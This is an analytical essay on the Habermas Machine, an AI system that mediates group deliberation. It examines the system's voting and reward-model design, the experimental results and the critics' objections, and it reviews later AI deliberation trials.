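Selecting statements by predicted scores helped. On questions that divided a group, the utilitarian version produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% for a version that skipped the selection. But when Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements chosen by each of the three functions, none did best by its own standard. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest average score had a higher lowest score than statements chosen to maximize it. The researchers suggest that the utilitarian version was already raising the scores of the least satisfied people,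 which left the other functions little to add.

The more basic problem is that any such formula assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's. People use rating scales differently, and someone who exaggerates how much they dislike a statement gains influence over the result. Training on comparisons does not remove the problem, because comparisons show how far apart two statements are for one person, but not how that person's scores relate to anyone else's. Adding ten points to all of one person's scores would not change any prediction about that person or which statement has the highest average, but it could easily change who appears least satisfied.

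Rankings avoid the need to compare how strongly different people feel. A participant can put a statement last but cannot score it a hundred points below the rest. Someone might still gain by ranking insincerely, or by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold so that the reward model predicts a more extreme ranking. Rankings also leave the system with no measure of how strongly each participant feels.

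### Where each part can be unfair

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that a language model set the political agenda. Before participants wrote any opinions, Chinchilla generated 10,000 questions from 175 written by the researchers, who then removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. That is a reasonable precaution in an experiment with strangers, but in a real consultation it would let the organisers control which disputes people could discuss. Palomo Hernández also notes that the design confines people to private contributions. Habermas's speakers answer one another, whereas participants here see other people's reasons only in the machine's summaries.

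The next risk is that all 16 drafts leave out someone's view, so that person cannot vote for a statement that includes it. The system discarded exact duplicates but had no way to make the drafts cover the group's range of opinion. Its training offers limited protection, because the researchers selected examples by average quality. Four ratings of 7 and one of 1 average 5.8, which is above the threshold of 5 that the LessWrong post reports, so a statement could become a training example even though one member of its group thought it very poor. Critiques give people who were left out a second chance, provided the revised drafts address the critiques. In the compulsory-voting session, the revised drafts were nearly the same as the first winner.

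Errors in prediction can be harder to notice. The votes in the simulated election are guesses, which may be more accurate for some people than for others, even though Tessler and colleagues call the election fair because each participant's vote has equal weight. The reward model has only a short text to work from, and it may do worse for people who write non-standard English, struggle to put their views into words, or hold opinions that were rare in the training data. The earlier system had a related problem. The researchers rejected about a third of the participants in its training data for rating the same statements inconsistently, so the model learned only from the more consistent raters.

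A small error can change the result. In the first example above, suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that the fifth person prefers A to B. A then beats both rivals by 3 to 2, and the system puts forward A instead of B. Participants can correct this with their own vote only if B, or a similar statement, is among the others they see. Designers could reduce the risk by letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, or by having the system ask a question when it is unsure. They could also have the system count several plausible rankings for each person, weighted by likelihood.

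Even with perfect predictions, the Schulze method reflects one idea of fairness, that a majority should prevail in each comparison. Suppose three people slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two find B acceptable but A intolerable. A wins by 3 to 2. This is awkward for a system meant to find what a whole group can endorse, and it supports Gabriel's doubts about adding up preferences. Choosing the statement with the highest minimum score would favor B, but it would bring back the problem of comparing one person's scores with another's and let a single member block a statement that everyone else wanted.

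The rule for counting votes is separate from the two language models, so designers could replace it or give minorities extra weight without retraining either model. In the experiments, the researchers chose the rule that participants voted under.

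## What the Habermas Machine experiments found and what critics dispute

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in a series of experiments with 5,734 UK residents, although each test included only some of them.

### Against human mediators

For this test, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. In each round, the other five compared a statement by the mediator with one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

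The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their base pay, but they were beginners, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with an experienced mediator. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126, and length affected how people ranked and rated the statements. When the researchers controlled for length, people still agreed more with the machine's statements.

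A panel of 155 people from outside the groups judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion than those of the human mediators. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", which seems to mean that they showed less of the writer's own opinion, not that they represented minorities better. Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to the machine's speed than to how far it outperformed the mediators, since it took seconds and they took several minutes.

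### Whether the critiques helped

In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised winner over the first winner 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. People might prefer a later text simply because they have put work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some from a version of the machine that received the critiques and some from a version that did not. Participants ranked the statements based on critiques higher, and length did not explain the difference. The revisions in the compulsory-voting session were slight, but across many groups the critiques evidently brought the text closer to what people wanted.

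The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other part. Gabriel co-wrote this follow-up essay, which the team presented in April 2025 at a workshop of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

### Whether people changed their minds

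Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers used these ratings to calculate group agreement, which is the percentage of a group on the majority side of an issue minus the percentage on the minority side. If four people in a group of five agree with a proposal and one disagrees, group agreement is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main experiments. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

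One person in a group of five who moves from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so one such move in every five discussions would produce an average rise of eight points. This fits participants' own reports, in which they said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved towards the group in 30.1%.

To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring views closer together, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Group agreement did not change. But these participants also wrote no critiques, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the group statements from that of the critiques. The groups with human mediators had no critique phase either, yet in an exploratory analysis their views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human's statement won. This suggests that a well-liked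 compromise statement shifts people's views whoever writes it, although participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement.

### What happened to minorities

About 77% of discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. Tessler and colleagues measured how much the minority influenced the group statements by using a model that converts each passage into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. They drew a line between a sentence agreeing with the proposal and a sentence rejecting it, then located every opinion and group statement along that line.

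Suppose the majority's opinions sit at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0. A statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. That was the average weight in the first statements, and it matched the minority's average share of the group, 29%. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, probably because people in the minority objected to the first version and the machine adjusted the text in response.

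The measure is crude. An opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported, and a statement can fall near the middle because it is vague, even if it mentions none of the minority's reasons.

Minorities got more than their share of the text, but opinion moved towards the majority more often. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that seeing more statements that leaned towards the majority predicted who moved. The majority may have had more persuasive reasons, or people may have noticed which way the group was leaning and followed it.

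### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowd-working platform. The last test used a citizens' assembly, a group of citizens chosen by lot to mirror the population and deliberate on public questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose as it had in the earlier experiments.

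Opinion across the whole assembly showed some shift in a common direction on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is fairly strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. With nine unrelated questions and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive in a little over a third of such assemblies. Views on Brexit did not change.

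Five shifts in one direction could also come from a political slant in the language model. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups tended to move towards a proposal when their statements leaned towards it, and found no significant link. That is reassuring, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. The assembly also skipped the phase in which members normally hear evidence and question experts, so when participants changed their minds on asylum and prisons, their only new information was what other members and the machine had written.

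### What an endorsement means

Critics dispute the meaning of these results more than the numbers. Endorsing a group statement means accepting a text, which is different from agreeing about a policy. Participants said in 66.6% of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, yet they reported no change of view in 60.3%. In at least 27% of cases, then, they preferred the group's text to their own without reporting a change of view. A good compromise can have this effect, but so can a text that is better written than what most people write in five minutes.

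Tessler and colleagues reply that someone may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process while still disagreeing with parts of it. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. That is a sensible aim for a mediator, but more modest than agreement. A council could be badly wrong if it read a heavily endorsed statement as proof of public support for a policy.

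### Private exchange and Habermas

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating. In his view, much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction the machine removes, because people learn what others care about by arguing with them. He also objects that the study did not measure trust, mutual respect or empathy, so nobody knows whether participants thought better of their opponents afterwards.

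Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept much of this, including that private mediation does little to build trust or reciprocity, but they point out that it frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never said they had felt pushed towards one. This partly answers Sætra's complaint, but people can learn about a view without coming to respect those who hold it.

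The experiments cannot settle the dispute because none of them compared the machine with people talking to each other. Participants in the comparison groups read either one another's opinions or a human mediator's statement, and could not reply to either.

Some of the dispute is about Habermas's theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Even on Tessler and colleagues' reading, agreement matters because good reasons brought it about. The Habermas Machine, however, selects statements based on predicted endorsement, and people can endorse a text for its tone or vagueness as well as its reasons.

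### Whether consensus hides conflict

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict is a permanent part of democratic politics and that institutions should give it a legitimate outlet. On this view, a statement that everyone can sign is suspect because it may leave out what people are fighting about. Palomo Hernández similarly objects that the machine's design overemphasizes the desirability of agreement.

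Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who cite Mouffe, reply that a group statement could also record disagreement, by saying that the group agrees on one point but is divided on another. That would be useful to a legislature, which could then vote on the disputed point. But they describe most of the statements in the study as declarations of what "we believe". No one has tested whether people would endorse a statement of their differences as readily as a compromise.

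### Who runs the machine

The same issue of Science carried *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik on this study and two others about individuals' attitudes. In a passage that Ball quotes in *Critical mass*, they say that preventing democratic erosion requires equal attention to political institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. Their argument applies to the Habermas Machine because a government could use it to hold an excellent consultation and then ignore the result, or could choose only questions whose answers it would like.

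Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the machine's statements should be proposals for people to revise or reject, never binding policy. They leave open who should train and operate such a system, which is a large gap because the operator chooses the questions, the training data and the voting rule.

Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue in a letter to Science, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, that participants' trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding how its designers tuned it and chose the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and some may have assumed that an algorithm is neutral. Sætra suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a machine wrote them. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the machine's success comes from the writing and how much from its reputation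 for neutrality.

### False claims and insincere ones

The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that misinformed participants may produce a misinformed group statement. They say that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that anyone who uses the machine for real decisions should make it part of a larger process with carefully selected participants. The comparison is only partly fair, because in a meeting someone can challenge a false claim as soon as they hear it. The machine can restate a false claim in fluent prose as the group's view, and a participant who knows better can object only in a private critique.

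The 2026 essay proposes that an AI system could brief people before they write or help them find sources, but acknowledges that such one-to-one coaching also creates opportunities for manipulation.

They also acknowledge that the method assumes people are sincere. People who used the system repeatedly might learn which exaggerations influence the result. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try this, because no policy depended on the outcome. They would have more reason in a consultation on a new road or a rent cap, and campaign groups could coach their supporters on what to write.

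### From five people to a thousand

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which democratic reforms struggle to achieve mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation together. An election has the first two but requires no deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the conflict, since a language model can read far more opinions than a human mediator. They also warn that a statement generated to win the endorsement of a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the machine had made up some of the opinions in its summary.

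They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

Layers make checking easier but carry a risk for minorities. Suppose 300 of the thousand residents share a view and sit three to a table, so that they are outnumbered at all 100 tables. If the table statements leave out their view, it never reaches the second level, even though 30% of the residents hold it. The researchers tested only small groups, so how often this would happen is unknown.

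### Later tests and public trials

Later work has mostly tested related systems. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes discussions in Greek about climate change and the UN's development goals, in which three general language models proposed compromises. Participants reached consensus with all three, and ChatGPT's proposals stayed closest to people's original positions. This is modest evidence that AI mediation can work outside Britain and without specially trained models, but it does not show that the Habermas Machine itself would work outside Britain.

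Using AI may deter some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a fair machine will produce statements for an unrepresentative group.

Michiel Bakker, a lead author on the Science study, has since worked on a system that takes less of people's time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users, who can correct them later. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. When agents wrote from what they remembered about their users, the opinions in a deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical. After an interview on the topic,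 the figure was 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. The agents were apparently losing some of the differences between users before a mediator could try to reconcile them.

British councils have begun a public trial with other tools. Waves, a €1 million project in Camden and South Staffordshire, uses the discussion platforms PSi and Remesh, according to New Local, one of the partners. Demos, the think tank that leads the project, reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that more than 1,200 Camden residents answered a question about adult social care in the first phase. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as the funder. Unlike the *Science* experiments, Waves involves public bodies that can act on what people say, the link to institutions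 that Nyhan and Titiunik found missing.

### Reflection before discussion

A newer Google DeepMind experiment uses AI only before people talk to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 people in the United States into groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

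Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and not to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a measure based on Habermas's ideas that gives credit for justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups (the effect size, d). About 62% of the chatbot groups beat the median control group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

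The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at first (d = 0.38). Overall, people's opinions changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, but more of that change came before the discussion for those who used the chatbot. This is some evidence that the chatbot prepared people to argue without steering them.

The control groups are also relevant to Sætra's objection. They had no mediator and no preparation, yet the distance between their most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale during the discussion. In the British study, people who only read one another's opinions did not converge. This contrast is what one would expect if being able to reply matters, but it is only suggestive because the studies used different measures, topics and populations.

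The language model that ran the reflection sessions also did the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with a second model's, had people check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. They also point out that every member of a group had the same preparation. In an ordinary online forum most people would skip it, and the experiment does not show whether one prepared person improves a conversation among unprepared people.
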